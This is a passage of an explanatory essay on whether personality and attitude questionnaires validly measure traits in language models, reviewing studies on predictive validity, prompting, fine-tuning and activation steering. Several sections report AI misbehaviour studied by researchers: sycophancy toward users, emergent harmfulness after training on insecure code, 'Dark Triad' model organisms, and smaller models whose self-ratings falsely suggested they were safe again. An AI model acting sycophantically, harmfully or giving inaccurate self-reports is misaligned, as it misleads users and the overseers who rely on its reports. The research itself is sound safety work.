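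A large first component can occur even when the traits are separate. If five traits all correlate at .30 with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × .30)/5, or 44%, of their variance, although most of each trait is distinct from the others. The percentage also depends on the number of scores. For 45 scores that all correlate at .30, it is 32%, and reaching 47.1% would take correlations of about .46.

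Plisiecki and colleagues' result doesn't show that models lack separate traits. More than half of the variance lies outside the first component, and 13 of the 45 scores correlate with it at .5 or less. The team also gave the BFI-2 one score instead of five, so the analysis couldn't test whether extraversion was distinct from agreeableness. But the result does mean that a researcher who interprets two models' different empathy scores as a difference in empathy has to justify that interpretation, because the models might differ just as much on mindfulness for the same reason.

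### What would show separate traits in models

A convincing study would measure at least three traits in many models built on different base models. The models would answer without personas, and the study would average each model's runs into one score per trait. One set of scores would come from balanced questionnaires, and another could come from people's ratings of the models' ordinary writing. Each trait should have its own raters, so that one person's overall impression of a model doesn't affect its ratings on several traits.

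The researcher could then subtract each model's conscientiousness score from its agreeableness score, once for the questionnaire and once for the text. Any influence that raises both scores equally cancels out. In the worked case, the two differences correlate at .53 if the traits are real and at zero if one shared habit explains everything. With about 26 independent models, the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .53. Subtraction can't remove the effect of a habit that changes one score more than the other, as flattery might.

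It is harder to show that questionnaire and text scores for the same trait correlate more strongly than scores for two different traits measured by the same method. With the worked case's correlations of .49 and .26, a researcher would need about 200 independent models for an 80% chance of showing this for one trait. Combining the evidence from several traits would reduce that number. Tests for people often fail this requirement too, so failing it would not by itself rule out separate traits in models. But if, in a large enough sample, the differences between trait scores on the questionnaire were unrelated to the same differences in the text, the researcher should stop interpreting the scores as separate traits.

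The general dimension could itself be a trait worth measuring. Campbell and Fiske point out that an answering habit one researcher wants to remove may be the trait another wants to study. For example, a study of extraversion would try to remove variation in how readily models claim inner experience, but another researcher might want to measure it. That researcher would still need a second method, such as counting how often each model describes feelings in ordinary conversation, and evidence that the result is distinct from socially desirable answering.

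## Testing whether the score predicts behaviour

A company that looks up a chatbot's agreeableness score usually wants to know how the chatbot will treat customers. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire. A questionnaire that predicted behaviour would save a lot of work, because a model can rate sixty statements in seconds, while studying thousands of its conversations is slow and expensive.

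### Choosing the behaviour

To test whether a score predicts behaviour, psychologists compare it with a behaviour they call the criterion. Theory or earlier research should link the criterion to the trait, and researchers should record the expected direction before looking at any scores. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) adapted four tasks from psychology. For risk-taking, the model played a card game in which it decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them. For sycophancy, here the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, asked again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and checked whether the answer changed. For honesty, they compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed the same answer. For implicit bias,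 the model paired names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". They used studies of people to decide which traits should go with which behaviours. For example, more agreeable people should conform more.

The behavioural test should share nothing with the questionnaire except the trait. If the model plays the card game in the same conversation in which it rated itself, its earlier answers can influence how it plays. If a persona prompt contains the word "agreeable", the prompt can change both the ratings and the behaviour. If another language model judges the behaviour, it may have learned the same ideas about what a good assistant sounds like. A multiple-choice question about what the model *would* do is another form of self-report. Contreras's 25 models ranked differently on such questions than on statements about the same habits, so even two kinds of self-report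 may not predict the same behaviour.

### A fair human benchmark

Personality scores predict single acts poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by much of the same team as Han's, cites evidence going back to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* that broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviours. At .20, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will show more of the behaviour about 56% of the time. Stated intentions predict behaviour better, with a correlation of about .47 in a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner, which raises the 56% to 66%. A correlation of .15 between a model's extraversion and its risk-taking is therefore roughly what a psychologist would expect in people.

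The benchmark also depends on how much behaviour the researcher averages. If a score correlates $r$ with each of $k$ acts, and the acts correlate $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with their average is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If a questionnaire score correlates with each single act at $r$ = .20, and the acts correlate with each other at $\rho$ = .15 (an invented value), the score's correlation with the average of twenty acts is .46. Researchers who average a model's behaviour over many different prompts should therefore aim for a correlation above .20.

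### Twelve models and the Big Five

Han and colleagues gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire, a questionnaire about self-regulation, and the four tasks. The models, all since superseded, ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model with three system prompts and three temperatures, three times per setting.

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Individual models varied more, from 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models to 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's confidence interval excluded 50%. If twelve models had no real link between trait and task, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one had an interval entirely above 50%.

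The team also gave the models personas. A persona described with agreeable traits strongly raised self-rated agreeableness under all three ways of writing the prompt, but it had only a small, inconsistent effect on sycophancy.

These results count against using a Big Five score to forecast a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about whether the models have traits. Within one model, the scores varied only because of the system prompt, the temperature and chance, and a stable trait would hardly change with those. Counting only the direction of each effect also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. The Big Five may also be too broad to predict how many cards a model turns over.

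### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Attitude questionnaires are closer to particular behaviours. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave three of them to 17 models. They then compared the scores with how 16 of the models behaved on tasks that people might give a chatbot, leaving out one model that followed the task instructions too poorly.

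| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as more of the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | Write 48 reference letters, half for "Kelly" and half for "Joseph" | More gender-stereotyped wording |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | Better-off areas for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Advise on 227 moral dilemmas | Advice that favours the value in question, such as loyalty |

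Questionnaire scores had either weak positive correlations with behaviour or negative ones, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models. The questionnaires still correlated with one another much as they do in people, which on its own would suggest good convergent validity. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of .47.

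Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible, and it means a company shouldn't treat a low sexism score as evidence that a model writes fair letters.

However, differences in model size alone could produce a negative correlation. A model can steer Black users away from wealthy neighbourhoods only if it can identify them, which smaller models may be less able to do. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had almost no racial gap in its recommendations (0.01 on an index of local prosperity), while the gap for Qwen 2.5 models grew from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Larger models also tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire. A researcher could test this explanation by prompting each model to rank the neighbourhoods by income,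 then comparing only the models that rank them correctly.

Pronouns alone can change the letters' scores. One of the five word lists that Jung and colleagues used covers "communal" language, which they count as stereotypically female, and it includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Suppose a 300-word letter about Joseph contains ten other communal words, three uses of "him" and nine of "his". Changing only the pronouns for Kelly raises the communal count from 13 to 22, because each "his" becomes "her". The odds ratio for that list becomes 1.75, and the average over all five lists becomes 1.15, although the two letters describe the candidates identically. The models' scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so some of the differences between models could come from how often they use pronouns.

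Random variation is a less likely explanation, because the letter scores' averages have a reliability of roughly .8, judging by how much the scores varied over five runs. But with only 16 models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.50 to .50.

### Specific intentions in one conversation or two

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested two possible reasons for Han and colleagues' result: that the Big Five are too broad, and that the models rated themselves and did the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers replaced the Big Five with items based on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, a person's attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape an intention, which leads to the act. The items name the act and its setting. For example, one states an intention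 to turn over cards carefully in this card game, whereas a Big Five item would mention only being cautious.

Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, did the four tasks. Each ran in 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed. The questionnaire for each task came in two versions that described opposite policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model and task. The researchers calculated the correlation within each model, then averaged the correlations across models. No prompt told the models to act consistently with their answers.

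When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlations averaged .40 on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the figure for human intentions. Big Five scores had almost no relation to behaviour under the same conditions. Even the trait that best predicted behaviour on each of these tasks had an average correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

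The researchers then gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The last two columns of the table show how closely a model's self-reports and behaviour under one arrangement matched those under the other.

| Task | One conversation | Two conversations | Self-report stability | Behaviour stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
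| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The honesty figures are based on the models' attitude to reporting confidence accurately, and the others on stated intentions. The average is .40 without the implicit bias task and .25 with all four tasks. In the implicit bias task, models behaved *more* stereotypically when they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had expected this task to be an exception, because implicit associations are not deliberate in people.

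Only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive link between score and behaviour across separate conversations. The link fell from .75 to .65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from .38 to .66 for Llama 3.3 70B. It fell from .72 to −.14 for Qwen3-235B, which had matched human patterns best in Han and colleagues' study.

The .40 is similar to the human figure of .47, but the human figure describes differences between people, while the .40 describes changes within one model as its settings and questionnaire change. The .40 therefore doesn't show that models which report more sycophantic intentions than others will also give way more. The researchers do state that differences between models in self-report correlate with differences in behaviour, and that this could help in choosing a model, but a correlation across eleven models would be very imprecise.

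### Priming and common causes

A model's answers could be linked to its behaviour through priming, in which the questionnaire or the answers, still present in the conversation, influence what the model does next. Alternatively, something that existed before the conversation, such as a tendency acquired in training, could affect both the answers and the behaviour, and only a common cause like this could be a trait.

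Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes priming, so a correlation that then disappears was probably due to priming. Sycophancy fits this pattern. The models still reported fairly similar intentions when the task was in another conversation, but they behaved differently. For Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the correlation between sycophantic behaviour in the two arrangements was about −.9, so they were most sycophantic in one arrangement under the conditions where they were least sycophantic in the other. A safety test that kept the questionnaire and the task together could badly misjudge how sycophantic a model will be with users, who don't give it a questionnaire first.

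The correlations for honesty and implicit bias remained when the questionnaire and the behavioural test were separated, so priming can't explain them. The researchers attribute both correlations to a shared origin in training. They suggest that safety training was more effective at teaching models to endorse fairness than at changing their associations.

The settings are another possible common cause. Both conversations used the same system prompt and temperature, so a prompt that made a model more careful could have affected both its answers and its behaviour. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers adjusted the sign of the behaviour score to match the policy in each version of the questionnaire. If a model's implicit bias is the same under both versions, reversing its sign for one splits the results into two clusters. If the model also endorses unbiased judgement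 more than quick intuition, those clusters produce a strong negative correlation, even if its answers and its bias never change together. The researchers report that the result for implicit bias also held in a comparison designed to remove a model's general style of answering. They couldn't run that comparison cleanly for honesty, and they call the honesty result provisional.

They also tried to give the models a more stable identity by replacing the changes in settings with 30 character descriptions. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. None of the nine models that had lacked a link between self-reports and behaviour gained one, and the link weakened in the two that had it. For honesty, it fell from .53 to .38. A company that gives its chatbot a persona may therefore get a distinctive and stable questionnaire profile without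 a matching change in the chatbot's behaviour.

### A questionnaire written for language models

All these questionnaires started from ideas about people, and models might differ in ways that those ideas miss. Contreras tested this by writing 240 statements about habits of chatbots, such as giving more background than a user asked for. Each of 25 models from 17 developers rated every statement 30 times, and factor analysis produced five groups of items:

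- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (keeping to instructions and withholding judgement)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (originality and confident opinions)
- verbosity (unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers)

The same five factors appeared in the first 15 runs and the last 15, and Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for each. By the usual standards, the questionnaire's reliability was excellent.

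To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from all 25 models, 2,500 replies in total. 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors. Three leading models rated the full set, except for replies from models made by their own developers. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges |
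|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, so the differences between models were real, but the questionnaire mostly failed to predict them. Claude Opus 4.6's self-rating for guardedness was two standard deviations below the mean, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating was near the average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above.

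Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation was .40, with a confidence interval from −.18 to .70, and ranged from .20 to .47 when Contreras left out one developer at a time. Self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It may be more closely related to the disclaimers and offers that readers notice, but the evidence for that is also weak.

Self-reports of responsiveness matched the AI judges' ratings better than people's, but the difference was barely significant (p = .04), even without correcting for the five factors tested. AI judges also have their own biases. Their verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. A researcher who relies on AI judges should check a sample of the judges' ratings against people's.

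Contreras also reports a mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, where the answers to some items were not flipped before scoring. The faulty guardedness scores, which correlated −.42 with the correct ones, had seemed to predict behaviour, but the correct scores did not predict it.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, so a low correlation could hide a strong link. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a correction:

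$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the criterion. The result estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure had random error.

To measure the reliability of people's ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed across models. For verbosity, the ratings' reliability was only .31, while the questionnaire's was .994. With these reliabilities, the highest correlation Contreras could expect to observe was √(.994 × .31), or about .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives about .71, a strong link.

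For guardedness, people's ratings had a reliability of .62 and the questionnaire's scores .975. Dividing the observed correlation of −.14 by .78, the square root of the product of these reliabilities, gives a corrected correlation of −.18. Unreliable ratings therefore can't explain why self-reported guardedness failed to predict behaviour. The same holds for deference, boldness and responsiveness, whose corrected correlations are −.18, .14 and .26.

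The correction adds no information, and it widens the confidence interval. For verbosity, the interval runs from −.18 to .70 before correction and from about −.32 to 1.26 after it. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the corrected figure of .71 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a perfect positive one. The reliability of .31 is also an estimate, based on 25 models. If the true reliability were .50, the corrected correlation would be .57.

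The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If AI judges and self-reports share a bias, the correction inflates the effect of that bias along with any real link. The correction also removes only the error that the reliability estimate captures. Contreras's raters all read replies to the same 20 requests, so the correction can't show how well the questionnaire would predict behaviour on other requests.

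### What a null result can exclude

Suppose a researcher with 25 models finds a correlation of .09 between one score and one behaviour. To calculate a confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

For $r$ = .09, $z$ is also about .09. With 25 models, the standard error is 1/√22, or .213. The 95% interval for $z$ is .09 ± 1.96 × .213, or −.33 to .51, which converts back to correlations of −.32 to .47.

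This interval easily includes .20, the usual upper limit for broad traits in people, and extends to almost exactly .47, the figure for intentions. The researcher therefore can't conclude that the score predicts behaviour worse in models than in people. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of models and also gives the chance that a study would find a significant correlation if the true correlation were .20 or .47.

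| Independent models | 95% interval around .09 | Chance of detecting .20 | Chance of detecting .47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −.51 to .63 | 9% | 33% |
| 25 | −.32 to .47 | 16% | 67% |
| 50 | −.19 to .36 | 28% | 94% |
| 200 | −.05 to .23 | 81% | over 99% |

Contreras's 25 models included four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Models from the same developer are not fully independent, so the effective sample size is somewhat lower than 25. He estimates that confirming the correlation of .40 for verbosity would take about 50 models.

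His overall result is more informative than a single correlation of .09 because it averages five correlations, whose errors partly cancel out. By repeatedly resampling the models, he found a 95% interval from −.07 to .18, which excludes a moderate average link. The reliabilities limit the correlations to about .65 on average, and dividing .18 by that ceiling gives .28, so a strong average link looks unlikely even after correction. But the interval applies to the average, and one factor could still predict behaviour well while the others don't. The interval for responsiveness alone runs from −.21 to .46.

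To show that a questionnaire is useless for some purpose, a researcher should choose the smallest useful correlation in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If a company would need a correlation of at least .50 to pick a chatbot by its score, a correlation of .09 across 25 models is enough to reject the questionnaire for that use. If a correlation of .20 would be useful, the company would need to test far more models.

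### What prediction would still leave unproved

Suppose a future study of 200 independent models finds a correlation of .50 between their agreeableness scores and the concessions they make in separate conversations, as rated by humans. A company could use the scores to choose a chatbot, as long as new models resembled the ones in the study, but the study would not have shown that agreeableness causes the concessions.

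The scores and concessions could both depend on something else that differs between models, such as size. If size correlates .60 with the scores and .60 with concessions, scores and concessions will correlate .36 even if nothing else connects them. The researcher can measure size and adjust for it, but developers seldom publish every training detail that might matter. Two unconnected kinds of training could also produce the correlation, as they did in the invented case of model M.

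A correlation with one behaviour doesn't show which trait the score measures. If conscientiousness scores predict concessions just as well as agreeableness scores do, the result isn't evidence for agreeableness in particular.

A model may have a trait even if its questionnaire score doesn't predict its behaviour. People and AI judges agreed that the models in Contreras's study differ in guardedness, so models may well have a stable tendency of that kind that their questionnaire answers don't reveal. A researcher would measure this tendency better by counting how often each model refuses ambiguous requests than by asking it how cautious it is.

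## Changing the model and watching the score and the behaviour

A researcher can test whether one property of a model produces both its score and its behaviour by changing the model and measuring both again. In the invented case of model M, retraining lowered the score but did not change the model's concessions.

Experiments that change a disposition are much easier to run on language models than on people. Psychologists can't give half their volunteers a more anxious personality. A researcher with access to a model can copy it, train a disposition into one copy, leave the other alone and give both the same questionnaire. They can also vary the strength of the disposition or train it out again. If a valid score is one that the attribute causes, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, changing the attribute should change the score.

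The researcher has to measure behaviour as well as the score, because otherwise nobody knows whether the disposition changed.

| Behaviour | Score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The score may register the disposition |
| Changes | Stays the same | The questionnaire misses the disposition |
| Stays the same | Changes | Something other than the disposition moved the score |
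| Stays the same | Stays the same | The intervention failed, so the questionnaire remains untested |

The top row supports the questionnaire only if the intervention changed the answers by changing the disposition. If it also taught the model what to answer, the score would have changed even if the disposition had not.

### Telling a model which character to play

The easiest intervention is a prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues took 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a Big Five trait, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. They paired each level with each of 50 short biographies to make 2,250 characters, then had 12 models answer a 300-item questionnaire as each character.

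In 11 of the 12 models, the requested level and the score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, and Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78. Scores for traits that the prompt didn't mention changed less. Flan-PaLMChilla 62B's median openness score stayed near 3.00 whichever other trait the prompt changed. The prompt controlled scores less well when it set all five traits at once. For Flan-PaLM 8B, the gap between extremely low and extremely high agreeableness shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64.

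The prompts also changed what the models wrote. Four models wrote social media posts as the same characters, and software rated the personality in the posts. The correlation between the requested level and the rating ranged from .47 (openness in Flan-PaLM 540B) to .89 (agreeableness in GPT-4o). Flan-PaLM's posts for extremely neurotic characters often contained "hate" and "stressed", while its posts for extremely calm characters often contained "happy" and "relaxing".

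This is good evidence that a prompt can shape a chatbot's style, but weak evidence that the questionnaire measures a trait, because the reasoning is circular. A model told to be extremely anxious only has to understand the word "anxious" to agree with "I worry about things" and to write a nervous post.

A rough calculation suggests that the prompt alone could explain the correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings of the posts, without any further trait. Requested levels correlated at .77 on average with the post ratings, and at .80 or more with the questionnaire scores in nearly every model. If the prompt were the only link between scores and ratings, they should correlate at between .62 and .77. The observed average was .67. The comparison is only loose, because these correlations come from somewhat different sets of characters.

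Vasiliuk and colleagues treated shifts of this kind as proof that the MMPI is valid for language models. They gave each model 100 everyday personas and added descriptions, each written to match one of 15 MMPI scales. The strong description for depression includes "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities". In large models trained to follow instructions, scores moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time for strong descriptions and 95–97% of the time for descriptions of the opposite trait.

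To check the descriptions, Vasiliuk and colleagues asked another language model to rank the three versions for each scale, and its rankings were consistent. A language model can therefore sort these descriptions by how depressed they sound, and it needs little more than that skill to move its MMPI answers in the right direction. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how a model should answer such a test, and that nobody knows how large a shift would be appropriate.

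A prompt experiment is still worth running as a minimum check. If a model's anxiety score doesn't rise when the prompt tells it to be anxious, the model probably isn't responding to what the items mean.

Models also don't always express prompted traits in their writing. Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, prompted four models for different levels of each trait. Mixtral 8x22B's questionnaire answers separated high from low neuroticism well, but its written answers to open questions leaned strongly towards low neuroticism even when the prompt asked for high. Across the four models, nearly half of the texts meant to convey a level of neuroticism had no detectable sign of the trait. Some of this may be a failure of detection, since human annotators agreed least on neuroticism and the automatic classifier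 did worst on it. But the mismatch resembles the earlier finding that personas changed models' self-reports without a matching change in behaviour.

### Training a behaviour without describing it

The circularity is easier to avoid if the researcher never names the disposition. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on examples that showed a particular behaviour but didn't describe it. They then asked the models about themselves, and the answers often described the learned behaviour.

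In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained one model to prefer a risky large reward to a smaller certain one, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation so that the user would say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". They then counted how often each model's answers about itself matched its training.

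| Trained behaviour | Answers that fitted the training |
|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% |

These results are the best evidence that a model's self-report can track a disposition that nobody described to it. But the questions were much more direct than those in a personality questionnaire. One was "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and in another the model was told that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. A questionnaire item such as "Is helpful and unselfish with others" covers many situations, so success with direct questions doesn't show that the total score on such items would change with the model's disposition.

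A model might also guess its trained dispositions from common sense. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ruled this out by making the dispositions random. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights on five features of a product. A character choosing a washing machine might care a lot about noise and little about price. The models learned only from pairs of products and the character's choice between them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights as numbers, then compared its answers with the weights implied by its own choices.

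Behaviour changed long before self-report did. After 1,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made choices that correlated at .82 with the intended preferences, but its reported weights correlated at only .25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83. In a comparison of model sizes, smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but none learned to report the new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their choices.

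A researcher would conclude that self-report misses the disposition if they stopped at step 1,000, but that it detects it if they stopped at step 3,000. Neither conclusion would hold for models in general. The reports also concerned how the model would choose on behalf of a character, which is different from a general disposition of its own.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained a harmful disposition into three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then tried to remove it. They first fine-tuned the models on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, both of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, another model rated how harmful the replies were, and the tested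 models rated themselves on qualities such as "harmless" or "harmful". The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| Retrained on correct answers | .43 | .14 |
| Trained on insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Retrained on secure code | .24 | .23 |

Before any of this training, harmfulness averaged .07. Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. The self-ratings therefore contained information about what the training had done, but they could also mislead. Retraining on correct trivia answers cut self-rated harmfulness by 77% but actual harmfulness by only 39%. The gap was in the two smaller models, while the full-sized model's replies returned nearly to normal. The smaller models' self-ratings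 after retraining would therefore have falsely suggested that they were safe again.

A model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions might call itself harmful simply because that is another wrong answer. This explanation fits the models trained on insecure code less well, and their self-ratings of harmfulness also rose, though by less.

Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, an established test with 36 items about values such as care and loyalty. They scored it so that more negative numbers meant a stronger lean towards the original models' moral outlook. Training on wrong trivia answers moved the average from −.17 to .09, away from that outlook, and retraining moved it back to −.30. Training on insecure code moved it from −.17 to −.29, so these models looked more committed to the original values even though their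 replies had become more harmful. The change did show up in their answers to direct questions. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute the mismatch to ambiguous items in the questionnaire.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, worked in the opposite order, fine-tuning models on questionnaire items. As few as 36 items produced significant shifts on other measures, and these shifts resembled the profiles of people with dark traits. This suggests that a model's answers to such items have something in common with its moral decisions. The result can't show that the questionnaire would detect a disposition that the model acquired in some other way, because training on the items is bound to affect the answers.

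### Changing the activations

A researcher can also alter a model while it runs. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed pattern to them:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $r$ is a direction associated with a trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. The prompt stays the same, so the researcher doesn't have to tell the model to be anxious.

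In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for a few undesirable traits, including sycophancy and "evil". They steered the model along these directions and had another language model judge how strongly its text expressed each trait. This tests whether a direction affects behaviour. To validate a questionnaire, a researcher would also have to give it to the same steered model.

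Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked at both kinds of output. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. They then recorded the model's activations as it took on each character's description, and used regression to find the direction in these activations that best predicted each trait score.

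To test the extraversion direction, researchers gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As they increased the steering strength $\alpha$, its choices moved from introverted to extraverted statements. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. Steering also had little effect on the model's answers to open questions, such as how it would talk to a dissatisfied customer.

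This looks like the case where the score moves and the behaviour doesn't, but the evidence on behaviour is thin because Frising and Balcells judged the open answers by reading them, without a numerical measure. They note that personality might have only a subtle effect on such answers, or that the situation might have overridden the steering.

Their direction also came from the model's own questionnaire answers, and five of the ten statements in the test came from that same questionnaire, so it is unsurprising that the direction shifted the choices. According to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), researchers who steer personality typically derive their directions from questionnaire prompts, descriptions of traits or the final words of responses. The first two methods can make steering circular, as prompting is.

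Behaviour is a better source for a direction. Bozoukov and colleagues searched for a single direction that made a fine-tuned behaviour, such as writing insecure code, more likely. They then added it to the activations of a model that hadn't had that fine-tuning. The model described its code as insecure in 87% of its answers, about as often as a fine-tuned model did. One change to the activations can therefore produce both the behaviour and the matching self-description, as a common cause would.

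The direction might instead make the idea of insecure code more prominent in everything the model writes. Asking the steered model about somebody else's code would help tell these explanations apart. A general tendency for the model to describe itself in alarming ways is a less likely explanation, because directions for risk-taking produced the expected answers about code only 18–22% of the time.

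Researchers can also look for a common cause of a model's choices and self-reports without steering. Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the self-reports. The similarity between the two patterns averaged .34 in the accurate models and .08 in the inaccurate ones, on a measure with a maximum of 1. This comparison doesn't require anyone to read the reports. But all the accurate models started from one partly trained model and all the inaccurate ones from an earlier version of it, so other differences between those two starting models could explain some of the gap.

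### A blind test of a questionnaire

These experiments suggest how to test a sum-score properly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agreeableness questionnaire measures a tendency to give way.

A trainer starts with 20 models and makes two copies of each. The first copy learns from negotiations in which the seller concedes a lot, and the second, the control, learns from the same number of negotiations with ordinary concessions. The control needs training too, because any fine-tuning might change how a model uses a rating scale. The trainer removes words such as "kind" and "agreeable" from the examples, along with any remarks the seller makes about itself. For half of the models, the first copy could learn to concede less than usual instead of more, so that a general change in tone isn't mistaken for a change in agreeableness.

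Testers receive each pair without labels. They give both copies the agreeableness items, with balanced keying and the answer scale in both directions, and a questionnaire on something the training shouldn't affect, such as tidiness. It makes sense to use separate inventories for training and evaluation, as *FATE-5* (2026) does when it trains models to express Big Five traits. *FATE-5* also evaluates dialogue. Other testers, who haven't seen the scores, measure concessions in new conversations and situations, such as agreeing on a date for a meeting.

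The unrelated scale makes it possible to subtract a general shift in the answers:

$$D = (S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{control}}) - (U_{\text{trained}} - U_{\text{control}})$$

$S$ is the agreeableness score, $U$ is the score on an unrelated scale, such as tidiness, and $D$ is the rise in $S$ minus the rise in $U$. If training raises agreeableness from 4.0 to 4.4 and tidiness from 3.9 to 4.3, $D$ is zero, and the model probably just describes itself more flatteringly. If tidiness rises only to 3.95, $D$ is 0.35. The unrelated trait should be about as desirable as agreeableness, or flattery could affect the two scores differently.

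The testers then use only the scores to guess which copy in each pair yields more. If they guessed at random, they would get at least 15 of the 20 pairs right only 2% of the time. If guesses based on the scores were right 80% of the time on average, they would have about an 80% chance of reaching 15. Pairs made from models that share a base shouldn't count as separate pairs.

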